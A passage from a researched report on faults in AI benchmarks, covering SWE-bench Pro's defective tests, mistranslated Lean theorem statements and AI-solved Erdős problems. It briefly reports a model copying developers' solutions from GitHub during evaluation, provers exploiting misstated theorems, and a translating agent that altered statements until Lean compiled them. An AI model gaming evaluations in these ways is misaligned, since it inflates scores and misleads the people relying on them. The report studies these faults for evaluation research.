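The two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers reported in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review in 4.1%. An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, posted online the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, had found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests provide an email address, so they don't check this case. One person ran the audit and relied on Claude for much of the analysis, so its overall counts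 are somewhat uncertain. The random sample is still an advantage because it includes tasks that gave no sign of trouble.

The same audit found a test that required incorrect behavior. The developers of Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had written an "is not one of" rule that behaved exactly like "is one of". They later corrected the rule, but SWE-bench Pro contains the earlier test, which a correct patch fails. A model that remembered the developers' faulty version would pass.

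### Scale AI's revision

Scale AI responded by revising the benchmark, as described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). It doesn't dispute that many tasks were faulty. Its team worked with colleagues from Reflection AI to repair 391 of the 731 tasks and remove 89, together 66% of the benchmark.

This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. More than half of the repairs changed the grading software or the computing environment, for instance by running only the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. Another 15 repairs fixed no defect. The fault closest to OpenAI's complaint, a test requirement missing from the instructions, affected 141 tasks, or 19%.

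When the tests required something that the instructions left out, the team usually added it to the instructions rather than changing the tests. In a task from Vuls, a security scanner, agents followed the instructions and reported an application as `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. The team added a requirement to remove the extension, and five systems then solved the task, which none had solved before.

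For each repair made during the main engineering review, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests, which showed directly that someone without the developers' answer could meet the specification. The new instructions also give every model the missing detail, so a model that remembers it has less of an advantage. However, models no longer have to work out what a vague request means, which is part of a programmer's job.

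Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks whose tests checked too little, since rewriting the instructions couldn't fix them. They also blocked internet access during the evaluation. One leading model had previously copied the developers' solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those without access to GitHub. The team acknowledges that blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

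### OpenAI's stake in the result

OpenAI had something to gain from showing that these benchmarks were faulty. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the Pro audit to 8 July, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in an index by Artificial Analysis. In June Artificial Analysis replaced Pro in the index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Codex's index score then rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

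Outside evidence nevertheless supports OpenAI's main finding. Scale AI, which had reason to defend its benchmark, repaired or removed most of it. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks, although they couldn't measure how often their judges were wrong on that benchmark. The independent audit of Pro found that a correct patch fails the Flipt test. Anyone can confirm that the pylint test imports a function that doesn't appear in the issue.

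A developer's interest is more likely to affect which tasks it examines than whether a particular fault is real. OpenAI started its audit of Verified from o3's failures, so the audit was one-sided in the same way as the physics audit. The 2024 screening avoided this by sampling tasks at random.

Scale AI's revision has a milder version of the same problem. One part of its review looked for reasonable patches from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 that the tests had rejected, and it found faults in 39 tasks that the other part had missed. Reasonable patches from other models could not lead to repairs in this way. Any resulting advantage seems small. Dan and colleagues report that Opus 5 came first on the revised benchmark with 99.4%, but GPT-5.6 Sol came sixth with 95.5%, behind models from Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI.

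## Theorem statements in Lean written by people and by language models

A proof in Lean avoids one weakness of SWE-bench's tests, which try a program on only some of its possible inputs. But somebody has to write the statement to be proved, and translating it from mathematical English into Lean can change its meaning without causing an error message.

### From an informal problem to a reported score

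Ammanamanchi and colleagues divide the making and running of a Lean benchmark into five steps.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | Does the kernel certify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informal problem | Someone picks a problem written in ordinary language | The problem is ambiguous or false | No |
| 2. Formal statement | A person or a model translates it into Lean | The translation changes the meaning | No |
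| 3. Proof | A model writes a proof | The proof has a mistake | No, but step 4 catches the mistake |
| 4. Kernel check | The kernel compares the proof with the formal statement | Very little | Yes |
| 5. Score | An evaluator counts the accepted proofs | The evaluator uses an outdated or unnamed version of the benchmark | No |

The kernel therefore protects the score against bad proofs but does nothing about bad statements.

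One problem in ProverBench, a set of 325 Lean problems, was wrong before it was translated into Lean. It gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. For n = 1 this gives x = 2 and y = 5, which doesn't satisfy the equation. The correct formula swaps x and u and gives x = 1 and y = 4, which does. Even a perfect translation of the printed problem would therefore be a false theorem. The actual translation added a second error by leaving out the definition of u.

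### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

The extreme value theorem is a standard result from calculus. It guarantees that a continuous function on a closed and bounded interval reaches a highest and a lowest value somewhere on the interval. The theorem also holds for compact sets, which on the number line are the closed and bounded ones. The half about the highest value looks like this in Lean:

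```
theorem extreme_value (K : Set ℝ) (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The assumptions, in brackets, are that K is a nonempty compact set of real numbers and that f is continuous on K. The conclusion, on the last line, is that there is a point x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) is at most f(x).

Two small changes produce statements that Lean will also compile.

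| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | None | True, and the proof needs compactness and continuity |
| Missing assumption | Delete `(hne : K.Nonempty)` | False, because an empty set has no point x |
| Swapped quantifiers | `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | True for any function at all, because x can be y itself |

No model can prove the second version. Almost any model can prove the third, which only requires that each value of f be no greater than some value of f. This holds even for functions with no highest value.

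Mathematicians often leave out the assumption that a space is non-empty. *Nonstandard Analysis and Constructivism!* (2017) states the theorem for a compact X and a continuous f without this assumption. *Fun with "Analysis I"* (2007) also omits it from the theorem, but explains one sentence earlier that every space in the paper is non-empty by definition. A translator who copies only the theorem into Lean will produce a false statement, so a faithful translation has to add the assumption.

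### The audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such faults and ran them on ProverBench and four other benchmarks: miniF2F (olympiad problems), ProofNet (undergraduate textbook exercises), CombiBench (combinatorics) and FormalMath, by far the largest of the five with 5,560 problems. Many of these benchmarks exist in several versions, and the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 statements in total.

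The programs reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. Neither number is an error rate, and the audit counted each version separately, so a fault that appears in several versions of miniF2F counts several times. Two of the seven miniF2F versions contain identical statements and differ only in how they divide the problems into training and test sets.

Half of the 398 proven findings (199) are axioms in ProverBench, meaning statements assumed without proof in a problem file. A benchmark shouldn't contain them, but an axiom doesn't by itself show that anyone mistranslated the problem. Another 79 are counterexamples, which show that the Lean statement is false.

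Most of the unproven findings are warnings about arithmetic. Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, so Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, sets both 2/0 and the real square root of −1 to 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is also 0. The programs give a warning when a statement uses one of these operations and they can't prove that the problematic case never arises. The auditors checked 55 such warnings in ProverBench by hand and judged 42 correct. In the other 13, the statement excluded the problematic case, but in a form that the program didn't recognise.

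Subtraction in Lean's natural numbers can make a true statement false, as it does in one FormalMath problem. The problem defines M as the numbers a² + 1 and N as the numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b, and concludes that N contains all of M and more. In ordinary arithmetic, the extra element is 1, which comes from b = 2. In Lean's natural numbers, however, 4 − 8 is 0, so b = 2 gives 5. The values b = 1 and b = 3, which should give 2, also give 5. N therefore contains neither 1 nor 2, but M contains 2, so the claim is false.

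CombiBench had a statement with the opposite fault. The problem concerns an endlessly repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The translator expressed "shortest" by assuming that no smaller number is a period. But Lean counts 0 as a period of every sequence, since shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and because anything can be proved from a contradiction, a model could prove this olympiad problem without any combinatorics. CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

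Other translations keep only part of the problem. An olympiad question from 1983 asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then asks when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. The Lean statement is true and makes sense, so no program could find the omission from that statement alone, and somebody has to read the original question.

One of the audit's examples suggests how difficult that reading can be. In a ProofNet exercise, T is a linear map on a finite-dimensional space V. The task is to prove that V has a subspace U that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the theorem needs this assumption, but it holds in any dimension. Mathlib accepts the axiom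 of choice, which guarantees that the null space has a complement, and the complement has both of the required properties. The translator did drop a stated assumption, but this only made the theorem more general.

### How faulty statements change scores

A false theorem statement lowers a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that they had proven faulty and that were impossible as written, and corrected them by hand. Two fairly small models had solved none of the originals. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Stronger models would presumably solve more of the corrected problems, so their scores would rise more.

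A theorem statement that is too weak raises a model's score. The auditors compared ProofNet with ProofNet#, a version in which people had repaired many of the translations, and found that repairing the weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the models they tested. They don't report the size of the drop.

These effects don't depend on whether the prover shares the translator's mistake. When an answer key is wrong, a model loses the mark unless it makes the same error. When a theorem is false, every prover loses the mark, including one that misread the problem in the same way, because the kernel won't accept a proof. A theorem that is too weak helps every prover. As long as someone else writes the statement, the effect of a fault depends on whether it makes the theorem harder or easier to prove.

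The two effects can cancel, and correcting only one kind of fault then makes the score less accurate. Suppose a model can prove half of the properly translated problems in a benchmark of 100. Ten statements are false, and another ten are so weak that the model proves them all. It proves 40 of the 80 sound statements and all ten weak ones, so its score is 50%, which is correct. If someone then finds the ten false statements by searching for counterexamples and corrects them, the score rises to 55%. The weak statements remain because they are true and so have no counterexamples. The repair is again one-sided, even though nobody looked at the model's failures.

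People discover some weak statements because a prover proves them with suspicious ease, as happened with a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. This depends on somebody reading the proof and wondering why it is so short.

### When a language model writes the statement

According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the makers of most Lean benchmarks now use language models to translate statements into Lean. The amount of human checking varies. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 76 tasks for which researchers chose the assumptions and conclusions and AI agents helped write the Lean. Every statement compiled, but the researchers compared a statement with its mathematical source by hand only if they thought it especially likely to go wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform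 MathArena, includes a prompt instructing the translating model to give no statement if it can't give a faithful one, which requires the model to judge its own translation.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often a Lean statement that compiles is also faithful to the original. They had various systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra into Lean, without proving them. Their main system, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, could get a draft from a specialised translation model, look up names in Mathlib, and compile its work and read the error messages.

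The agent produced a translation that compiled for 87.2% of the textbook statements, but only 57.7% passed the researchers' test for faithfulness. To pass, a translation had to compile and score at least 9 out of 10 from both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared it with the original. The agent itself ran on GPT-5.2, so one of the graders was the same model that produced the translations. Gemini added little protection, since it accepted 98.7% of the outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted, and models from different companies may well make the same mistakes.

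Three blinded reviewers read all 67 of the agent's translations that had compiled but failed the test. By majority vote, they judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. One expert read 70 of the 131 translations that both models had accepted and agreed that 67 were faithful. If that rate holds for all 131, about 125 are faithful. Adding the 13 wrongly rejected ones gives roughly 138 faithful translations out of 227, or 61%, slightly above the models' figure of 57.7%.

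The human verdicts can be wrong too. One textbook statement says that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation looks like a word-for-word copy, but it is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions but lacks the identity. GPT-5.2 gave the translation 6 out of 10, Gemini gave it 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. Across 69 rejected translations with human labels, any two of the reviewers agreed on only 70–75%. Checks in Lean later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations.

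### What compiler feedback does to meaning

Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with every combination of its three tools, which shows where the unfaithful statements came from.

| Tools available to GPT-5.2 | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Compiler feedback only | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| All three | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Compiler feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also produced about eight times as many unfaithful ones that compile. A model that gets an error message can fix the translation, but it can also change the statement until the error disappears. The agent's prompt also asked it to check the meaning, but its run ended as soon as Lean reported success, whether or not it had done so.

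With feedback, runs that took one or two steps produced an accepted translation 83% of the time, compared with 12% for runs of 19 to 24 steps. Difficult statements take more steps, so this doesn't prove that repeated repairs lowered the acceptance rate. But the decline was much smaller in the runs without feedback, from 35% to 19%.

In one confirmed error, the original had a condition about every loop in a region of the complex plane. The agent's version, which compiled without error, introduced a loop but never referred to it again, so the condition always held.

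### Newer models and an older reviewer

GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled in 94.3% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5's in 96.0%. GPT-5.2, the only grader this time, accepted 83.3% for each model. It had accepted 20.7% of its own translations under the same conditions.

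The researchers then examined the 54 translations by the two newer models that had compiled but been rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them first, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed them second. They attributed only 4 rejections to translation errors, 32 to grading errors by GPT-5.2, 11 to faults in the textbook statements, and 7 to one or both of the last two. In nine cases, Lean proved that two translations were equivalent although GPT-5.2 had graded them differently, so at least some of GPT-5.2's grades were inconsistent.

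A short formula explains why a reviewer that worked well on one system can do badly on a better one. Let e be the share of a system's compiling translations that are unfaithful. Suppose the reviewer wrongly accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones and wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If m and f are both 10% and the system gets 30% of its translations wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. For the same reviewer, that share falls to 8% if the system gets only 1% wrong.

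This result for the newer models has three weaknesses. Opus 5.5 helped to review its own translations, and the same two-stage review had missed about one error in six when the researchers tried it on translations with human labels. More importantly, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so this check, too, could not find errors that GPT-5.2 had missed. The textbooks are also publicly available online, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training.

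### Silent correction of false statements

Textbook statements are nearly always true, so they don't test what a translator does with a false one. If someone uses Lean to check a model's reasoning and the translator turns the model's false claim into a true theorem, Lean will prove the theorem and the mistake will pass as verified.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this silent correction and describe a way to detect it without anyone reading the Lean code. They started with 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 made a small change to each step to make it false. The system under test translated both versions into Lean, and a separate model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove or refute each translation. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if the prover proves the translation, the translator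 must have changed the step's meaning.

In one example, a step begins with a number x for which 3ˣ = 5, and a false version of the step replaces 45 with 51. The translation model Kimina correctly treated x as a real number in the true version, but made it a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false conclusion followed from it.

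All four specialised translation models in the comparison silently corrected many false steps. Goedel, which handled true steps best, silently corrected the most false ones on three of the four problem sets. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, since developers train the specialised models to produce statements that Lean can prove. That is plausible, but the two groups also differ greatly in size, and the experiment doesn't show whether training or size explains the difference.

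The method catches a change in translation only if it turns a false step into a true theorem or a true step into a false one. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could pass perfectly by translating every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1. The proofs are mechanical, but someone still has to judge whether each altered step is false. Three language models rated the alteration as successful in 97.8% of cases, and people who checked a sample of 219 mostly agreed with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was also one of the translators under test, so it translated false statements that it had written itself.

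### How much the safeguards leave to judgment

A counterexample is the most reliable evidence that a Lean statement is wrong. The audit's program tries small cases, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10, and a single case where the statement fails proves it false. A related program checks for contradictory assumptions, like those in the problem about periods. Neither program shows whether the translator or the original author made the mistake. The ProverBench equation, for example, would have been false in any faithful translation. Both programs would also pass the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers swapped, because the swapped version is true and its assumptions are consistent.

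Back-translation tries to compare meanings by having a model turn the Lean statement back into English, which a person or another model then compares with the original. Its weakness is that a translator fluent in mathematics tends to leave out assumptions that mathematicians usually leave unstated. For example, someone translating the false version of the extreme value theorem, which lacks the assumption that the set is nonempty, will probably write that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. The textbook statement omits the same assumption, so the two match and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

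Equivalence proofs look stronger. If Lean can derive a new translation and a trusted one from each other, the two should have the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues took 40 translations that their expert had confirmed and compared them with 183 other accepted translations of the same statements. Lean proved 113 pairs equivalent, including 67 in which the two statements were written quite differently. The other 70 were undecided, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. The whole comparison still depends on the expert's judgment of the 40 confirmed translations.

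Two statements can also be logically equivalent without having the same meaning. Any two theorems imply each other, because each can be proved without using the other. By that standard, the extreme value theorem is equivalent to the trivial version with its quantifiers swapped. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting the search for proofs and requiring each proof to use the statement it started from.

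*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), a workshop paper, proposes a test that needs no trusted translation. A language model reads the English statement and writes other statements that should or shouldn't follow from it. Lean then tests whether the translation has the same consequences. The method detected 89.6% of faulty translations in the paper's own benchmark, compared with 63.3% for a model that only read both versions, and it wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones. However, the paper defines a faithful translation as one that is provably equivalent to an acceptable one, which makes any provable theorem a faithful translation of any other. In practice the test works only to the extent that Lean's automatic search can't prove the consequences within 30 seconds without using the translation. The benchmark also contains the kinds of error that the method targets, such as swapped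 quantifiers and dropped assumptions, so the method may do less well elsewhere. And if the model misunderstands the English, its list of consequences will be wrong too.

Model reviewers can in principle notice any kind of fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two on 92 already labeled problems, asking about six kinds of error separately. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, and 30% of its warnings were correct. These figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because a warning about the wrong kind of error counted as false even if the statement was faulty in another way. Still, a benchmark author who uses such a reviewer must sort through several false alarms for each real error, which takes someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics.

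The system in *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first mistake in a written proof and gives weight to a result from Lean only as far as the Lean statement matches the original claim. A model scores how well the two match in their assumptions (P), in their conclusions (C) and as a whole (H), each from 0 to 1, and the system combines the scores as √(P × C) × H. A translation that keeps every assumption but loses the conclusion therefore scores zero. On 350 olympiad problems, the system correctly located the first mistake, or recognised that there was none, 81% of the time, compared with 72% when the underlying model judged the proofs directly.

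Researchers' instructions to such reviewers also differ on unstated assumptions. *ReForm* (2025) uses a prompt that forbids unjustified additions and automatic corrections. *CriticLean* (2025) uses a checklist that includes whether the translator has "appropriately added" the conditions that mathematicians usually leave unstated. For the extreme value theorem, a reviewer who takes the first instruction literally could object to the assumption that the set is non-empty, while one who follows the second should insist on it. The second reviewer would be right, but only because of a convention that appears in neither the theorem nor the Lean code.

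## Open problems stated in Lean

When a Lean benchmark uses a solved problem, its authors can check the formal statement against the known solution. If somebody proved a theorem decades ago and a model refutes the Lean version, the Lean version must misstate the theorem. An open problem has no known solution to check against, so the first sign of a misstatement may be that a model succeeds. Someone then has to decide whether the model solved the problem or only found the mistake.

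The best-documented cases come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand problems before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Contributors to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library have translated many of the problems into Lean. A Lean statement in that library can therefore depend on how Bloom interpreted the original problem and how the translator interpreted Bloom's version.

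### Erdős problem 124

Problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of several bases. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the available powers are 1, 3, 9, ...; 1, 4, 16, ...; and 1, 7, 49, .... Each power of each base may appear at most once in a sum, so a sum can include up to three 1s. In two collections published in 1997, Erdős asked whether such sums produce every sufficiently large whole number. He required the bases to be different whole numbers of at least 3, and the total of 1/(d − 1) over all bases d to be at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

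Erdős had published a harder version in 1996 with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li. It allows only the powers from dᵏ upwards, for some k of at least 1. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, because if all the bases were even, every allowed power would be even and no sum could be odd. The 1997 version doesn't need this condition, since every base supplies a 1.

Those extra 1s make the 1997 version easy. Suppose someone takes the pieces in increasing order and the next one is N. For each base d, let q be its smallest unused power. The pieces already taken from that base add up to (q − 1)/(d − 1), and q is at least N. Over all the bases, the pieces taken so far therefore add up to at least

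(N − 1) × Σ 1/(d − 1) ≥ N − 1

If the earlier pieces can produce every number up to their total, adding N leaves no gap, and the sums eventually produce every whole number. The 1996 version omits small pieces, which reduces the total by a fixed amount, so the argument can fail.

In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a December 2025 guest post on the Xena mathematics blog, Alexeev describes selecting several open problems for Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. He left it running on a Friday night and learned by email the next morning that it had solved problem 124.

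In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, replied that someone familiar with the problem should first confirm the formal statement, and remarked that the proof was very short. Bloom then pointed out that the problem had two versions. Aristotle had correctly proved a version that Erdős asked in at least one source, but its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version in the 1996 paper.

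The Lean statement matched Erdős's 1997 wording, so any mistake was probably his. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version but written it down wrongly. Bloom also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant the question as printed.

The library now lists the two versions separately. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* credits Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the 1997 version, and gives the 1996 version, with the condition on common factors, as a conjecture. Aristotle and GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 a few weeks later. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own, so the earlier solution to problem 124 evidently didn't qualify.

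### Misstatements that a known solution exposed

Alexeev also describes two misstatements in problems that people had already solved. One was in the Lean version of problem 480, which required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on this error. Fan Chung and Graham's earlier solution had ruled out a counterexample to the actual problem.

The statement of Problem 56 lacked an assumption that mathematicians had taken for granted. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian had disproved the conjecture in 1994 with a counterexample that had one parameter equal to 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise their work, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters as small as 2. Experts would probably have found such a small counterexample already if it were valid, which suggested that the statement was faulty. Alexeev added the assumption and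 formalised the 1994 counterexample.

After such corrections, a system's results may no longer count as solutions. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, found counterexamples that often led to changes in the problems. Partly for this reason, none of the Lean solutions on Bloom's site in December 2025 came from AlphaProof. Alexeev writes that misstatements were more common than he had expected and that mathematicians need better tools for finding them.

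### FrontierMath Erdős

In September 2026 Epoch AI released a benchmark made entirely of open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom picked 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on his site, looking for the most interesting and difficult. Each had to be a problem whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Where Erdős's question was unclear, Bloom chose the reading that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest one.

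A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. This format required choices about what to count. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A model that proved one could immediately disprove the other two and earn three of the 68 marks.

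Fifty of the Lean statements came from the Formal Conjectures library, and Bloom chose which to use when the library had several for one problem. AI wrote the other 18 under Epoch AI's direction, and Bloom reviewed each for faithfulness. He had learned Lean in 2022 to formalise one of his own proofs. Still, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that "we are not Lean experts, and so errors may exist", and at release the team was looking for more expert reviewers.

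Other benchmarks of this kind have had less review. OEIS Open, a set of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, uses statements that an AI system translated. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* reports running models on these translations unchanged and asks readers to check before relying on a result.

A program called Comparator decides whether a solution to a FrontierMath Erdős problem counts. It confirms that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, without changing any definitions or assuming anything beyond Lean's standard axioms, and then rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel. These checks make it hard for a model to cheat, but the published method has no separate rule for a proof that exploits a mistake in the trusted statement, so such a proof would pass and receive credit.

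Allowing disproofs also changes how faults affect the score. In the Lean benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited, a false statement could only lower scores. In FrontierMath Erdős, a model can earn the mark by disproving the statement, so a mistake that makes a conjecture false can raise scores just as much as one that makes it trivial. A mistake that makes a problem harder would lower scores very little while models fail nearly all the problems.

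Epoch AI gave each model one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A single misstated conjecture could have accounted for half of the best score.

GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1, a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Epoch AI had metered the model at another model's lower prices, so the attempt cost $405 and the team excluded it from the score. In further attempts with different settings and often larger budgets, the model solved problem 1 again and also solved problems 548 and 571, which brought its total to five.

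### A short proof of a famous conjecture

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, is an interesting test because GPT-6 Astra's proof is surprisingly short. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k.

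The proof lists the graph's points in every possible order and, for each order, counts the edges at the first point. If the graph has m edges, this gives 2m(n − 1)! in total, because each edge has two ends and each point comes first in (n − 1)! of the orders. A separate argument, which builds up the tree step by step, shows that a graph without the tree can't have a total greater than (k − 2)n!. Therefore

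2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

This argument uses ordinary graphs and would make sense to someone who had never seen the Lean statement. That is strong evidence that the model didn't exploit a mistake in the translation. The model also succeeded in only one of three attempts, at a cost of $363, whereas a mistake like the one in problem 480 would probably have been cheaper to exploit.

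Bloom wrote informal accounts of all five solutions. He and Adamczewski are confident that the proofs are correct, but say that mathematicians have not properly digested them. Bloom thinks the proof of problem 571 is the most difficult of the five and expects that working out how it relates to earlier research will take time.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents its own models' results on long-standing open problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the release lists twelve main results in Lean, so someone checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The accompanying file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

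On 6 October OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many include Lean proofs, and that OpenAI acknowledges the rest could contain errors. Mathematicians still have to check every step of the argument in the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

The release included solutions to many of the FrontierMath Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from any source. These outside solutions don't count towards any model's benchmark score. Anyone can compare a Lean proof of one of these problems with the statement that Epoch AI published in September, before the manuscripts appeared. This helps guard against a developer choosing a convenient reading of a problem after finding a proof. The other manuscripts lack this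 safeguard unless someone outside OpenAI had already formalised the problem.

### When a proof seems too easy

A surprisingly easy proof is evidence that the formal statement is wrong. If many capable people have tried to solve a problem, they would probably have found a short solution if one existed, whereas nobody has tried to prove the misstated version. The evidence is weaker for obscure problems. Bloom pointed out that problem 124 had been open for almost 30 years but may not have received serious attention, and that he had just put it on the website and moved on.

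Buzzard argued more generally that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. He cited a theorem of logic that some provable statements have shortest proofs arbitrarily many times longer than the statements themselves. James Hanson objected that the statements behind that theorem are artificial, and that the theorem doesn't rule out a three-page elementary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hanson's objection is sound. He did agree that it was reasonable to guess that problem 124 had been written down incorrectly.

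The prover's ability also affects how strongly a short proof suggests that a statement is faulty. Suppose 10% of the statements in a collection have a fault that makes them easy to prove. A weak model finds short proofs for half of the faulty statements and 1% of the sound ones, so about 85% of its short proofs exploit a fault. A stronger model finds them for 90% of the faulty statements and 10% of the sound ones, so only half of its short proofs exploit a fault. A short proof was a useful warning for problem 124, but it would produce more false alarms with a model that can find a short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture.

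The length of the Lean code is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result missing from Lean's mathematical library.

People decide that a proof is too easy after seeing the result, so the decision can be unfair in either direction. A developer may prefer the reading its model solved, and a sceptic may rewrite a problem every time a model solves it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent tried 353 Lean statements from Formal Conjectures. One of the problems, number 741, used the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory. The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, while a third remains open. Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved, but someone who insisted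 on the third meaning could disagree.

Checking statements only after a success is also selective, because reviewers would find misstatements that gave a model undeserved credit but could miss ones that made a problem harder. In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested testing a model on everything in Formal Conjectures as of a fixed date and reporting misstated problems separately from successes and failures. Readers could then see which results the reviewers rejected.

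Such a report would still need to justify each rejection without relying on how easy the proof was. For problem 124, Bloom could point to the 1996 paper, which set out the harder question long before Aristotle existed. If reviewers can't find a similar difference between the formal statement and what mathematicians had meant, they should accept the proof, however short it is.

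## Experiments on whether separate authors make separate errors

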